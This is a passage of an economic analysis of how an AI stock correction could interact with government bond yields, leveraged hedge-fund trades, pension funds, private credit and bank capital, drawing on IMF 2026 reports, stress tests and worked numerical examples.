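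These findings weaken the case for expecting bonds and shares to fall together in an AI correction. Most joint falls since 2020 came during the inflation of 2021–23 or the oil shock of 2026. Disappointing AI profits would mainly be a shock to demand, because companies would invest less and shareholders would spend less. The recent correlation between bonds and shares comes from years without a large fall in AI profits.

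In the week that chip shares fell 6.7%, German yields also fell, and the US ten-year yield slipped to 5.00% at about the same time. But French bonds, French shares and the euro all fell, and France's ten-year yield rose to 1.78 percentage points above Germany's, the widest gap since late 2011. Investors apparently still wanted government bonds but chose more carefully whose to buy. One week is weak evidence, especially since France had budget troubles of its own.

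Even when bonds and shares fall together, bonds can reduce an investor's losses. Morningstar's *How Portfolio Diversification Works in Inflationary Periods* found that bonds can provide significant protection when inflation is high. If shares fall by 20% and bonds by 2%, an investor with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds loses 12.8%, compared with 20% for someone who owns only shares. For a finance minister, however, even a small fall in bond prices is unwelcome, because it means higher yields, which make new borrowing more expensive.

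### How much relief a government would get

Falling yields would help a government much more slowly than an AI correction would hurt it. In the example with debt at 126% of GDP, the correction added 2.8 percentage points to the debt ratio in a year. If yields fell by one percentage point and the government replaced 30% of its debt that year, it would save about 0.4% of GDP in interest. The saving would exceed 1% of GDP a year only if yields stayed low until the government had replaced nearly all its debt.

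Foreign investors might also be less eager to buy US bonds in a crisis that began in the US technology industry. In the IMF's October scenario for an AI bust, the dollar weakens as share prices plunge. Suppose the US ten-year yield falls from 4% to 3%, which raises the price of a typical bond by about 8.5%. If the dollar also loses 10% against the euro, a German investor who owns the bond loses about 2%. That investor might do better to buy German bonds. If foreign investors did so, the US government would get less relief than it did in 2001.

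Poorer countries may get no relief. Dabla-Norris and Valdes warned that a change in investors' appetite for risk could widen emerging markets' spreads and sharply reduce their ability to sell bonds. If the US yield falls by one percentage point but a country's spread rises by two, the country pays one point more on new borrowing. An AI correction could therefore make borrowing cheaper for Germany but more expensive for a government with a weak credit rating.

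### When the two risks reinforce each other

Standard economics suggests the following results for a large economy with high public debt:

| Shock | Government bond yields | AI share prices | Public debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce energy raises inflation | Rise | Fall | Worse once higher interest and slower growth outweigh the help from inflation |
| Investors lose confidence in the budget | Rise, but may fall in safer countries | Fall | Worse |
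| AI profits disappoint while inflation is low | Fall | Fall | Worse, with some relief from cheaper borrowing |
| AI profits disappoint while inflation is high | Could rise or fall | Fall, by more if yields rise | Worse, with little relief |
| AI raises economic growth | Rise | May rise | Better if tax revenue grows too |

Rising bond yields and falling AI share prices reinforce each other most clearly after an inflation or budget shock. Yields rise first, which lowers AI share prices even without bad news about AI. Lower share prices then reduce tax revenue, and if investors respond to the weaker budget by demanding a larger term premium, yields rise again.

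When the trouble starts with disappointing AI profits and inflation is low, the risks partly offset each other. Central banks can cut rates, and they had plenty of room in late 2026, when the US two-year yield was 4.69%. Companies also borrow less. Public debt still rises because governments lose revenue and growth slows, but a jump in yields is unlikely to add to the strain on governments that investors trust.

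High inflation makes the outcome much less certain, because a central bank may hesitate to cut rates until it sees inflation slowing. If the discount rate rose from 8% to 9% while an AI company's expected growth fell from 5% to 4%, the company would lose 40% of its value.

Wu told Yicai that people were most worried about a sharp rise in government bond yields, because so much of the financial system depends on these bonds. This worry makes economic sense, since higher yields usually lower AI share prices, while a fall in AI share prices raises yields only in certain conditions.

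Those conditions could also develop after a correction begins. In the first weeks, investors might buy US bonds for safety and push yields down. A year later, with tax revenue lower and the deficit wider, the Treasury would have more bonds to sell, and investors might want a higher yield to keep buying them.

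## How leveraged investors and lenders could amplify a shock

The IMF believes that whether a correction in AI share prices or a jump in government bond yields becomes systemic depends on weaknesses elsewhere in the financial system. In most of these cases, an investor or lender suddenly needs cash and has to sell assets or stop lending to get it.

### From bond losses to sales of AI shares

Banks, hedge funds and other investors routinely pledge government bonds as collateral for loans. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that higher yields would make this collateral less valuable. When collateral loses value, lenders can usually ask for more. Borrowers who cannot provide it may have to sell assets, which could push prices down further.

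Suppose a fund owns $100 million of ten-year government bonds. It pledges them for a loan of $95 million and spends the money on AI shares. The lender applies a 5% haircut, meaning it lends 5% less than the bonds are worth to protect itself if their price falls. Yields then rise from 4% to 5%, and the bonds' value drops to $92.3 million. With the same haircut, they support a loan of only $87.7 million. The lender makes a margin call, demanding the missing $7.3 million in cash or extra collateral, and the fund sells AI shares to pay it. If the lender also becomes nervous and raises the haircut to 10%, the fund has to find about $12 million instead.

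Borrowers who face margin calls and have no spare cash will often sell whatever they can sell fastest. That could include shares in the largest AI companies, which trade in huge volumes every day. The selling could push AI share prices down even if the companies have had no bad news. If prices fall far enough, investors who borrowed against AI shares will face margin calls too. Funds with spare cash can avoid selling, so the effect depends on how many borrowers have kept some in reserve.

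Some hedge funds sell before a lender asks, because they try to keep their leverage at a fixed level. *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*, a policy brief that draws on work by international regulators, argues that this can force funds to unwind positions suddenly. A fund with $20 of its own money and $80 of debt has assets worth five times its own money. If those assets lose 4% of their value, the fund has $96 of assets and $16 of its own money, a ratio of six. To get back to five, it has to sell $16 of assets, a sixth of what it owns.

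In April 2026, IMF staff named two other possible amplifiers in the stock market, leveraged exchange-traded funds and option sellers. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises its investors a multiple of the market's daily return. A fund that promises double the return needs $200 of exposure to shares for every $100 of investors' money. If the market falls 5%, it has $190 of exposure and $90 of investors' money, so it has to sell $10 of shares that day to return to double. A dealer that has sold put options, which give investors the right to sell it shares at a fixed price, loses more as the market drops and often sells shares to protect itself.

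### The trade between government bonds and futures

Hedge funds have become large holders of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, mainly through a strategy called the cash-futures basis trade. A Treasury future is a contract to buy or sell a bond on a set date at a price agreed today. Pension funds and other asset managers like to buy futures because doing so requires only a small deposit, and their demand often makes futures slightly expensive compared with the bonds. A hedge fund can profit by buying the bond, selling the future, and delivering the bond when the contract ends.

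The gap is tiny, so the trade is worthwhile only with a lot of borrowed money. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of Treasuries. It borrows $99 million through a repo, pays $1 million itself, and deposits another $1 million with the clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers of futures. After interest costs and coupons, it expects to make $50,000 in three months. That is only 0.05% of the value of the bonds, but 2.5% of the fund's own $2 million, or about 10% a year.

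Higher yields alone pose little risk to the fund. If yields rise and the bonds lose $5 million, the futures it sold gain about $5 million. The clearing house pays this gain in cash each day, and the fund passes the money to its repo lender, which requires more collateral because the bonds are worth less. If yields fall, the payments go the other way.

The danger comes when bond and futures prices move apart, or when the terms of the loans change. Suppose investors everywhere are selling bonds for cash, so the fund's bonds lose $5 million while its futures gain only $4 million:

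| What happens | Cash the fund still needs, after its futures gain |
|---|---|
| Repo lender keeps the haircut at 1% | $0.95 million |
| Repo lender raises the haircut to 2% | $1.9 million |
| Clearing house also doubles the deposit to $2 million | $2.9 million |

The fund could recover its $1 million loss by waiting, because it has already fixed the price at which it will deliver the bonds. But it now needs more cash than it put into the trade. If it can't find the money, it must sell its bonds and buy back its futures, which pushes the two prices further apart and causes losses at every other fund with the same trade. A fund can also fail without any loss, because repos often last only a day or a few weeks, and if lenders decline to renew them, the fund has to repay $99 million at once.

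In April, IMF staff estimated the size of the basis trade at roughly $1 trillion. Nobody reports the trade directly, so they inferred its size from hedge funds' net sales of Treasury futures and from repo data. The estimate is rough because hedge funds may also sell futures for other reasons. Randall reports that hedge funds' share of all Treasuries rose from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, and that the basis trade accounted for much of the increase.

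The positions that hedge funds had unwound by October were reportedly financed with repos secured on US and euro area government bonds. IMF staff considered this an improvement but still worried about the large amount of leverage that remained. An orderly reduction helps mainly by leaving less to unwind later. It is weak evidence of how the remaining positions would be unwound, because the funds that left could choose when to sell and had willing buyers. Borrowing also did not fall everywhere. The Bank of Canada's *Non-bank financial intermediaries*, part of its 2026 review of financial stability, found that hedge funds had further increased their use of repos to buy government bonds over the previous 12 months.

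### Lessons from March 2020

The main evidence that the trade can cause trouble is the Treasury market's breakdown in March 2020, though hedge funds' role in it is disputed. *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026) says that hedge funds unwinding Treasury positions contributed to the turmoil that led the Federal Reserve to intervene. *Hedge funds are not a source of systemic risk*, a paper by the industry group MFA, argues instead that mutual funds, pension funds and foreign governments' accounts were the largest sellers, and that hedge funds often kept or added to their positions. MFA also points out that the Treasuries hedge funds usually hold for this trade rose in price compared with other bonds, which would be odd if the funds had been selling them heavily.

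MFA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its point about the largest sellers is serious. Still, when mutual funds start a sell-off by raising cash for their own investors, hedge funds can make it worse if the sales trigger margin calls. Hedge funds also owned a smaller share of Treasuries in 2022 than they do now, so a full unwinding today may have a larger effect than their behavior in 2020 suggests.

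### What the IMF found about crowded trades

The second chapter of the October GFSR examines hedge funds more broadly, using data on more than 25,000 funds in 78 countries going back to 1990. The funds' assets grew from $3.9 trillion in 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026. Peck calculates that $7.7 trillion of the 2026 total is borrowed, so hedge funds hold about $2.60 of assets for each dollar of their investors' money. According to Xinhua, they still hold only about 5% of the nonbank sector's assets.

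A much larger figure, $42.2 trillion, includes the face value of the funds' derivatives, which are contracts such as futures whose value depends on another asset. This figure greatly overstates what the funds could lose. In the basis trade above, the fund would count both $100 million of bonds and $100 million of futures, although gains on one usually offset losses on the other.

The chapter's main result concerns crowding, when many funds own the same assets. In periods of stress, volatility was about 10 percentage points higher for the shares most exposed to crowded hedge fund positions than for the least exposed, and falls from peak to trough were 4 points deeper. Nordqvist (2026), in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*, adds that prices also fell further where the funds had more leverage or their investors tended to withdraw money at the same time.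 Crowding and leverage together had a stronger effect than either alone.

This fits the theory well. A fund that must sell is in much more trouble if the likely buyers own the same shares and are selling too. But hedge funds may also prefer volatile shares, so crowding may not explain the whole difference. An additional fall of 4 points is painful but not catastrophic, at least on average. The IMF is concerned about the rare cases in which one fund's selling forces another to sell.

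### A hedge fund's AI losses in July 2026

Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund run by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, came close to such a case three months before the GFSR. It had gathered well over $20 billion in about two years and had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets. It owned shares in the memory chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the computing provider Nebius. These shares fell steeply in July as investors worried about higher borrowing costs and the scale of AI spending.

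Situational Awareness's lenders made margin calls, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the shares that the fund had bought with borrowed money. Shares in the portfolio's companies rose on the day the news came out, perhaps because traders had been expecting a long series of forced sales.

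Citadel paid less than the market price and later closed the positions at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an awards article in the trade publication Risk.net. The fund's investors took heavy losses, but no wider crisis followed. Christian Lundblad, a finance professor at the University of North Carolina, argued in a discussion of the IMF chapter that investors who make excessive bets should sometimes "take it on the chin."

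The rescue worked because one buyer, Citadel, had plenty of money and could act quickly. If several large funds had needed to sell the same AI shares in the same week, Citadel might have demanded a much lower price, or might have been dealing with its own losses.

### Pension funds and insurers

Pension funds and insurers usually borrow much less than hedge funds and can often wait years for prices to recover, so they have helped calm markets in the past. IMF staff think they are becoming less dependable in this role because they have put more money into assets that are hard to sell, including private credit, and have increased their use of derivatives.

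Derivatives can leave even a healthy pension fund short of cash. Many funds use them to protect against falling interest rates, which would make future pensions more expensive to provide. When yields rise instead, the derivatives lose value and the fund must pay margin calls immediately. Future pensions also become cheaper to provide, so the fund's finances may improve overall, but that improvement doesn't give it cash to meet the calls.

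British pension funds had this problem when yields jumped in September 2022. Many had used leverage in a strategy called liability-driven investment. They sold government bonds to meet margin calls, and the sales pushed yields higher still, until the Bank of England bought bonds. A speech from April 2026 on the BIS website compares this episode with 2020, when investors withdrew money from funds that held assets such as corporate bonds, which are hard to sell quickly. In both years, central banks had to take extraordinary measures to get markets working again.

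Illiquid assets make the problem worse because they leave investors with less to sell. Suppose a pension fund has $70 billion of listed shares and bonds and $30 billion of private loans and property. If the listed assets fall by 20%, to $56 billion, and the fund sells $10 billion of them to meet margin calls, it has $46 billion of them left. The illiquid assets now make up almost 40% of the fund, up from 30%, if their reported value hasn't changed. The fund may then stop committing money to new private loans, including loans for data centers.

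Vamvakidis and Wu also warned that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers. Funds with different managers will probably respond to a shock in different ways, but if a few managers run most of the money, one manager's change of strategy can cause many funds to sell the same assets at once.

### Lenders that have promised credit on demand

Many direct-lending funds, which make up a large part of the private credit industry, have promised to lend companies more money on request. In normal times only some companies borrow this money, but in a crisis many borrow as much as they can in case it isn't available later.

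Suppose a fund has lent $1 billion, has promised companies another $150 million on demand, and has $30 million in cash. It plans to borrow anything else it needs from its bank. If the companies all ask for the promised money in the same month, the fund needs $120 million from the bank just when the bank may want to lend less. The fund could ask its own investors for money or sell loans at a discount. It would probably also turn away new borrowers, and the IMF expects the companies that most need credit to be among those that lose it.

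An AI correction could cause this kind of squeeze, because private lenders are helping pay for data centers. Weaker AI companies would draw on their credit lines and might then miss payments. Lower AI share prices would not directly force the lenders to sell, since their loans don't trade on an exchange.

IMF staff were fairly calm about private credit in April. They wrote that the mismatch between what funds owe at short notice and what they can quickly sell appeared limited to semiliquid funds, which let investors withdraw some of their money at regular intervals. Most other private credit funds lock up investors' money for years, so they can't suffer a run in the same way. But the staff saw signs that more borrowers would default, which could make investors worry about other kinds of company debt.

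### How losses reach the banks

Nonbanks get much of their credit from banks. The largest banks act as prime brokers to hedge funds, lending them money and securities and handling their trades. Banks also lend to private credit funds, and often to the same companies those funds lend to. They trade derivatives with pension funds and insurers. The New York Fed's *NBFIs in Focus* (2025) describes hedge funds as major counterparties of the largest banks, meaning the two are often on opposite sides of the same contracts.

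US banks' loans to nonbanks rose by 18% in 2026 and their exposures to private equity and private credit by 30%, according to October GFSR figures quoted by World Socialist Web Site. IMF staff did not consider the private equity and private credit exposures systemic by themselves, but wrote that they could become "a meaningful source of losses under severe stress." A year earlier, according to Hedgeweek, a small number of US and euro area banks had exposures to nonbanks of more than five times their capital, so a 20% loss on those exposures would wipe out their capital.

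Banks would rarely lose that much, because they are usually repaid first. If a private credit fund holds $100 of loans and owes its bank $40, the loans have to lose 60% of their value before the bank loses anything. Banks are more likely to run short of cash. Hedge funds, private credit funds and ordinary companies may all draw on their credit lines in the same week, and a bank that has to fund them all may cut lending to everyone else.

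Prime brokers can still lose large sums when a client borrows from several of them and none knows the total. In March 2021, the investment firm Archegos collapsed after using derivatives to make huge bets on a few shares. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Some banks that sold the shares sooner lost little.

IMF economists estimated that when hedge fund returns rose or fell by around 2 percentage points, the returns of their prime brokers moved by 1.4 points in the same direction that month. But banks and hedge funds react to much of the same news, so it is hard to know how much of this comes from the lending between them. The ties matter most for banks that are already weak, and IMF staff found that links with nonbanks are deepening at the banks that would fall below regulatory capital limits in the IMF's stress test.

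### What could contain a shock

Strong banks and companies are the main protection. A bank with plenty of capital can take a loss on one hedge fund and still lend to others, and a profitable company doesn't have to draw on all its credit lines as soon as trouble starts. Lower household debt also helps, because fewer families would default on their mortgages if share prices fell, so banks would face fewer losses at once.

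Hedge funds usually help markets work. They buy assets that others want to sell, and by trading on small price differences they keep the prices of similar bonds close together. This role has become more important since the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators made it harder for banks to trade with their own money. Hedgeweek reports that German and Italian officials have acknowledged the benefits for government bond markets. In Britain, hedge funds account for more than half of electronic trading in government bonds. Strict limits on hedge funds' borrowing could therefore raise governments' borrowing costs in ordinary times.

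The industry also argues that hedge funds use less leverage than banks and have no guarantee from taxpayers. Hedge funds do use less leverage on average, with $2.60 in assets per dollar of investors' money, while a typical bank's assets are at least ten times its capital. But some funds use far more, such as the one in the basis trade example, which has $50 of bonds for each dollar of its own and no insured deposits to rely on if its lenders withdraw.

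Regulators may also struggle to tell which funds are dangerous. Hedgeweek's *IMF calls for closer monitoring as hedge funds expand market footprint* reports that IMF staff called the industry inherently opaque and said much of its growth came from leverage, including through derivatives. A fund can spread its derivatives among several banks, each of which sees only its own share.

### The Financial Stability Board and the BIS

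The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the world's large economies, shares the concern about hedge funds' bond trades. IMF staff cited the FSB's 2026 work when they wrote in April that a disorderly unwinding of the basis trade could make Treasury yields more volatile. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, had previously warned that highly leveraged positions could worsen market stress if funds unwound them quickly. The day before the IMF published the full GFSR, the FSB released Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, announcing it under a headline about the FSB's work on AI and stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency.

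In a November 2025 speech, the BIS linked the weaknesses to two changes since the 2008 crisis: governments sold far more bonds, and tighter regulation led banks to hold back. Investment funds and hedge funds grew fastest in the banks' place. By this account, rules that made banks safer also moved some of the risk to institutions that regulators watch less closely. In June 2026, the BIS warned of much the same triggers as the IMF.

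Pablo Hernández de Cos, general manager of the BIS, said that about 70% of the dollar repos that hedge funds arrange directly with a lender have no haircut, as do about 50% of those in euros, according to *Central bank body BIS warns of hedge fund leverage*. With no haircut, the fund in the example above would borrow the full $100 million and have only its $1 million futures deposit at risk, so the $1 million loss would use up all its money. Some of these loans are safer than they look, because the lender may also hold other trades with the same fund that would gain value if the bonds lost value.

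## What the IMF's scenarios and bank stress test found

Banks lend to hedge funds, private credit funds, governments and AI companies, so trouble at any of these can spread to banks. For the October GFSR, IMF staff tested whether the world's banks could absorb an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and a correction in AI share prices all at once. Banks as a whole withstood the combined shocks, but those with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, Vamvakidis and Wu reported.

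### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count heavily and most government bonds count little or not at all. A bank with $7.2 billion of capital and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

In a stress test, economists imagine a crisis by choosing paths for growth, unemployment, interest rates and market prices over the next few years. They then estimate what each bank would earn and lose, based largely on past downturns. They subtract the losses from the bank's capital and recalculate its capital ratio.

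Suppose the bank above has lent $70 billion, owns $20 billion of government bonds, and must keep its ratio above 8%. Expensive energy and high interest rates bankrupt some of its borrowers, and it loses 4% of what it has lent. Yields rise, so the half of its bond holdings that it values at market prices loses 8% of its value. An AI correction costs the bank another $0.4 billion on loans to data center developers and to funds that own AI shares.

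| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital before the crisis | 7.2 |
| Profit before losses | +1.2 |
| Losses on loans | −2.8 |
| Losses on government bonds | −0.8 |
| Losses linked to AI | −0.4 |
| Capital after the crisis | 4.4 |

The bank's capital ratio falls to 7.3%, which is below its limit. A second bank with the same business and losses, but $8.4 billion of starting capital, ends at 9.3% and passes.

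The first bank is still solvent, with assets worth $4.4 billion more than it owes, but it needs another $0.4 billion of capital to meet the limit. If it can't raise that from shareholders, it can cut its risk-weighted assets by $5 billion instead, most likely by lending less. When many banks do this in the same recession, even healthy companies have trouble borrowing.

Higher yields can also help a bank. If it earns two percentage points more on new loans and pays depositors only one point more, its profits grow. The danger is greatest for a bank that owns many long-term bonds and loses its depositors. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after it sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

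### How serious the 22% is

The IMF wrote that the strength of the banking system as a whole may hide "pockets of weakness". The World Socialist Web Site pointed out that these pockets are large, at more than a fifth of the world's banking assets. According to 后, the IMF also acknowledged that the scenario would expose a large share of vulnerable banks.

The 22% measures the size of the weak banks, not their losses, which would be far smaller. It also doesn't distinguish banks that end just under their limit from those that end far below it. If the weak banks all had risk-weighted assets equal to 60% of their total assets and ended half a percentage point short, they would need new capital worth 0.3% of their total assets, which shareholders could probably provide. If they ended three points short, they would need 1.8%, and some might have to turn to their governments, which already have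 too much debt.

Vamvakidis and Wu don't state how far share prices fell or how much yields rose in the test. The result would be alarming if it took only a 20% drop in AI shares and a one-percentage-point rise in yields, but much less so if it took a 60% drop in AI shares. They also don't divide the damage among the three shocks, so the 22% can't be attributed to an AI correction alone.

The combination is harsh because inflation keeps yields high, so banks lose money on their government bonds as well as their loans. All three shocks are less likely to occur together than any one is to occur alone, but they are not independent, because higher yields reduce AI share prices. The IMF also warned that energy shortages could weaken the AI boom, according to 后's (2026) account of the WEO, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*.

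### Whether banks have become weaker

In the 2025 test, the banks that fell below their limits held 18% of global banking assets. The two tests used different scenarios, though Vamvakidis and Wu call the new figure an increase. The 2025 test assumed stagflation, meaning weak growth and high inflation. The IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) charts the assumed paths of growth, unemployment, short-term and long-term interest rates, the gap between those rates, and the extra yield on corporate bonds. The annex has no chart of share prices, whereas the 2026 scenario included an AI correction.

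The tests still have a lot in common. Continuum Economics, a research consultancy, describes the 2025 shock as large and says it included a jump in government bond yields. In that test, some large euro area banks and medium-sized US banks would have needed new capital, although the results were better than in the IMF's 2023 test.

The rise from 18% to 22% could therefore mean that banks have become weaker, that the new scenario was harsher, or both. IMF staff could separate the two by running the 2026 banks through the 2025 scenario. Even then, a small change could look large, because the share would rise by several percentage points if a few of the world's biggest banks slipped from just above their limits to just below. The level is better evidence than the change, since two different severe scenarios, a year apart, each left about a fifth of the banking system short of capital.

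### The commodity and bond market scenario

The stress test measures damage to banks, while the October WEO examines damage to growth and inflation in a box on risks to its baseline forecast. The box compares how several scenarios, including one that IMF staff call the "commodity and bond market scenario", affect GDP and other economic variables.

In recent years, IMF staff have usually built such scenarios with a model that links the large economies through trade, commodity prices and interest rates. They change a few assumptions, use the model to calculate the effects, and report the difference from the baseline forecast. If a scenario lowers world GDP by 1% in 2027, growth that year is about 2.4% instead of the forecast 3.4%. Growth can return to normal in 2028 even if GDP stays 1% below the baseline permanently.

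The scenario's name refers to two shocks, higher commodity prices and trouble in bond markets. The IMF expects the first to hurt most when supplies are physically interrupted. Price increases caused by lost supply reportedly do larger and longer-lasting economic damage than those caused by fear of conflict. The second shock raises long-term borrowing costs in the major economies, which slows growth there and makes credit more expensive elsewhere.

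In October, IMF staff treated an AI bust as a separate case, in which share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The WEO also considers a broad fall in asset prices caused by investors becoming less optimistic, rather than by AI or the war. Households would spend less, and money would leave emerging markets for safer assets, weakening their currencies and widening their governments' spreads. The bank stress test therefore combines the risks in the IMF's warning more directly than the other October exercises.

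Modelling an oil shock, a bond sell-off and an AI bust in separate scenarios makes it possible to tell how much damage each would do. But if an oil shock and an AI bust happened together, the loss could exceed the sum of their separate losses. A central bank could respond to an AI bust by cutting interest rates, unless an oil shock had already raised inflation.

### How the April scenarios compared with events

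In April 2026, when the war was only weeks old, IMF staff were so unsure of its course that they replaced their usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which assumed that disruptions would fade by mid-year. They also published two worse scenarios.

In the adverse scenario, energy prices rose further and stayed high. World growth fell to 2.5% in 2026 and inflation reached 5.4%. In the severe scenario, the war did more damage to energy infrastructure, financial conditions were tighter, and the public lost confidence that inflation would come back down. Growth fell to about 2%, which would have brought the world close to a recession, and inflation rose to just above 6% by 2027. The IMF expected the effect on emerging and developing economies to be almost twice that on advanced ones.

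Events since then provide a rough check on the adverse scenario. It assumed that oil would average $100 a barrel in 2026, compared with $82 in the reference forecast, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in July. By October, the IMF expected an average of almost $96, about three-quarters of the way from the reference price to the adverse one. Yet its 2026 growth forecast was 3.1%, the same as in April, and its inflation forecast was 4.7%, well below the adverse scenario's 5.4%.

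AI investment offset part of the damage. Energy markets also adapted, as importers found other routes and suppliers, governments released reserves, and users switched fuels or used less. Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's director of research, said in Bangkok that growth in 2026 would have been 2.5% without these adjustments, the Thai news site ThaiPublica reports.

That matches the growth rate in the adverse scenario, though perhaps partly by coincidence. The scenario was a reasonable estimate of the effect of expensive oil on its own, but it was a poor guide to 2026 because many other things changed too. Tenreyro warned that some of the adjustments, especially the use of stored oil, were nearing their limits. Another shock of the same size could therefore do more harm.

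### Earlier estimates of an AI correction

Before the war, IMF staff estimated in the January 2026 WEO update that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%* reports that staff had just raised their 2026 forecast to that rate. A correction would therefore have left growth at about 2.9%, a noticeable slowdown but far from a world recession.

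In April, the staff instead estimated how a 20% fall in US share prices would affect the risk of very high public debt. The January figure is about growth in a single year, while the April figure is about an unlikely outcome for debt two years ahead, so comparing them doesn't show whether the IMF became more worried between January and April.

By October, a correction could do more damage than estimated in January because hyperscalers were borrowing more, foreigners owned more US shares than ever before, and high inflation would make it harder for central banks to cut interest rates. On the other hand, the October baseline already included some cooling of AI demand. The January figure still gives a useful order of magnitude for a moderate correction, but a crash like the one after 2000 would do more damage.

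### How much growth depends on AI

An AI correction can reduce economic activity by no more than the boom has raised it, unless the correction also damages other industries. Jason Furman (November 2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6%, or a little under $200 billion a year.

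The figure seems small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $6 billion of that buys foreign chips and equipment, US GDP rises by only $4 billion. The other $6 billion adds to production abroad. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). South Korea is one of the main beneficiaries, and the IMF expects foreign demand for its chips to help its economy grow by 3.3% in 2026. A halt to data center construction would therefore reduce US GDP by less than US spending suggests, and South Korea's GDP by more.

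Furman's estimate can be consistent with the BIS's view that investment became an important driver of unexpectedly strong US growth. Although an extra 0.3% of GDP is small compared with the whole economy, it is large compared with a typical forecast change. Forecasters often miss by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and the IMF raised its forecast for world growth by just 0.1 points between July and October.

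Furman's figure also helps show the source of the damage in the IMF's January estimate. The United States makes up about 15% of the world economy by the IMF's weights, which adjust for price differences between countries, so losing 0.6% of US GDP would directly lower world GDP by only about 0.1%. The IMF's estimate is about four times as large, so most of the loss must come through other channels, such as tighter credit, lower exports from Asia and losses to shareholders in other countries.

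A correction could also take away more than the boom has added. Companies that have built too many data centers may build almost none for several years. A 20% fall in all US shares could reduce spending by about 1.4% of GDP, which is more than twice Furman's figure, partly because he estimates only the gain from the boom so far.

Furman called the signs that AI had raised productivity "debatable and not large". If he is right, little of today's output depends on AI. Businesses could also keep using AI after a crash. The immediate risk to growth is that a crash would reduce spending on AI and the wealth of people who own AI shares.

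### What the models leave out

A scenario assumes the bad event has happened, so it can estimate the loss if AI shares fall, but not the chance that they will. The WEO's box shows how uncertain its growth and inflation forecasts are. IMF staff have usually based such estimates on the size and frequency of past shocks. This method gives a reasonable idea of how far growth might be from the forecast, but it can't give the odds of an AI correction because there have been so few comparable booms.

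The models also rely on past relationships that may not hold in a crisis. If a one-point rise in yields has usually raised loan losses by a certain amount, a model may predict twice that amount for a two-point rise. But losses could more than double, because many borrowers who can cope with a one-point rise might fail after a two-point rise. Models based on average relationships are especially poor at capturing forced selling by leveraged funds.

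IMF staff partly addressed this problem in 2025 by adding risks from nonbanks to their bank stress test. They assumed that nonbanks became riskier and borrowed all the money that banks had promised them. The IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025) reports that capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 10% of US banking assets and about 30% of European banking assets.

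A bank's ratio can fall in this way before the bank loses any money. The second bank in the example above ended the crisis with $5.6 billion of capital and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. If funds then draw on their credit lines and add $8 billion to those assets, its ratio drops from 9.3% to 8.2%. The bank still passes, but it has little room for losses on the new loans.

This exercise measures the strain nonbanks put on banks. It doesn't follow the next steps, in which banks refuse to lend more, funds sell assets to raise cash, and falling prices cause new losses at the banks. The IMF's 22% result could therefore be too low if forced selling is severe. It could also be too high, because banks can cut dividends or raise capital early in a crisis, and central banks can lend to them or buy bonds.

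The IMF notes that regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia have begun to test banks and nonbanks together. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. It then asked them again, this time accounting for how their combined responses would worsen the shock. Some funds had planned to borrow more through repos than the banks were willing to lend.

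## What the IMF advised on public finances, and the objections

The IMF mainly advised governments to put public debt on a sustainable path before a shock arrives. High debt, renewed inflation and higher borrowing costs leave policymakers less room to support the economy afterward. IMF staff therefore advised them to focus on resilience, transparency and preparation, according to Xinhua.

### The fiscal advice

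The IMF became more insistent during 2026. Its *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), published in April, warned in the foreword that investors were becoming less forgiving, but referred to rebuilding buffers once conditions had stabilized. By October, Rodrigo Valdes was telling governments to "act now", before markets forced a more painful adjustment. He told reporters that conditions had changed and that "we dialed up the urgency of our message", according to AsiaOne.

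In a speech on 7 October, Georgieva said that governments could not keep delaying, according to Associated Press' *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). On 14 October she called advanced economies, namely the United States and European countries, the "worst offenders" on debt.

Valdes wanted the countries with the greatest fiscal risks to act first, according to a notice the IMF (2026) released with the October Fiscal Monitor. He also said there was "no general need for additional fiscal support", meaning extra spending or tax cuts to help the economy. Dabla-Norris and Valdes recommended that large advanced economies with high debt adopt concrete measures within a credible medium-term plan, based on realistic assumptions.

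The assumptions behind a budget plan matter a great deal. If a plan assumes growth of 3% a year and the economy grows by only 2%, GDP will be about 5% lower than planned after five years. If taxes raise 30% of GDP and spending goes ahead as planned, the deficit will be about 1.5% of GDP larger than promised.

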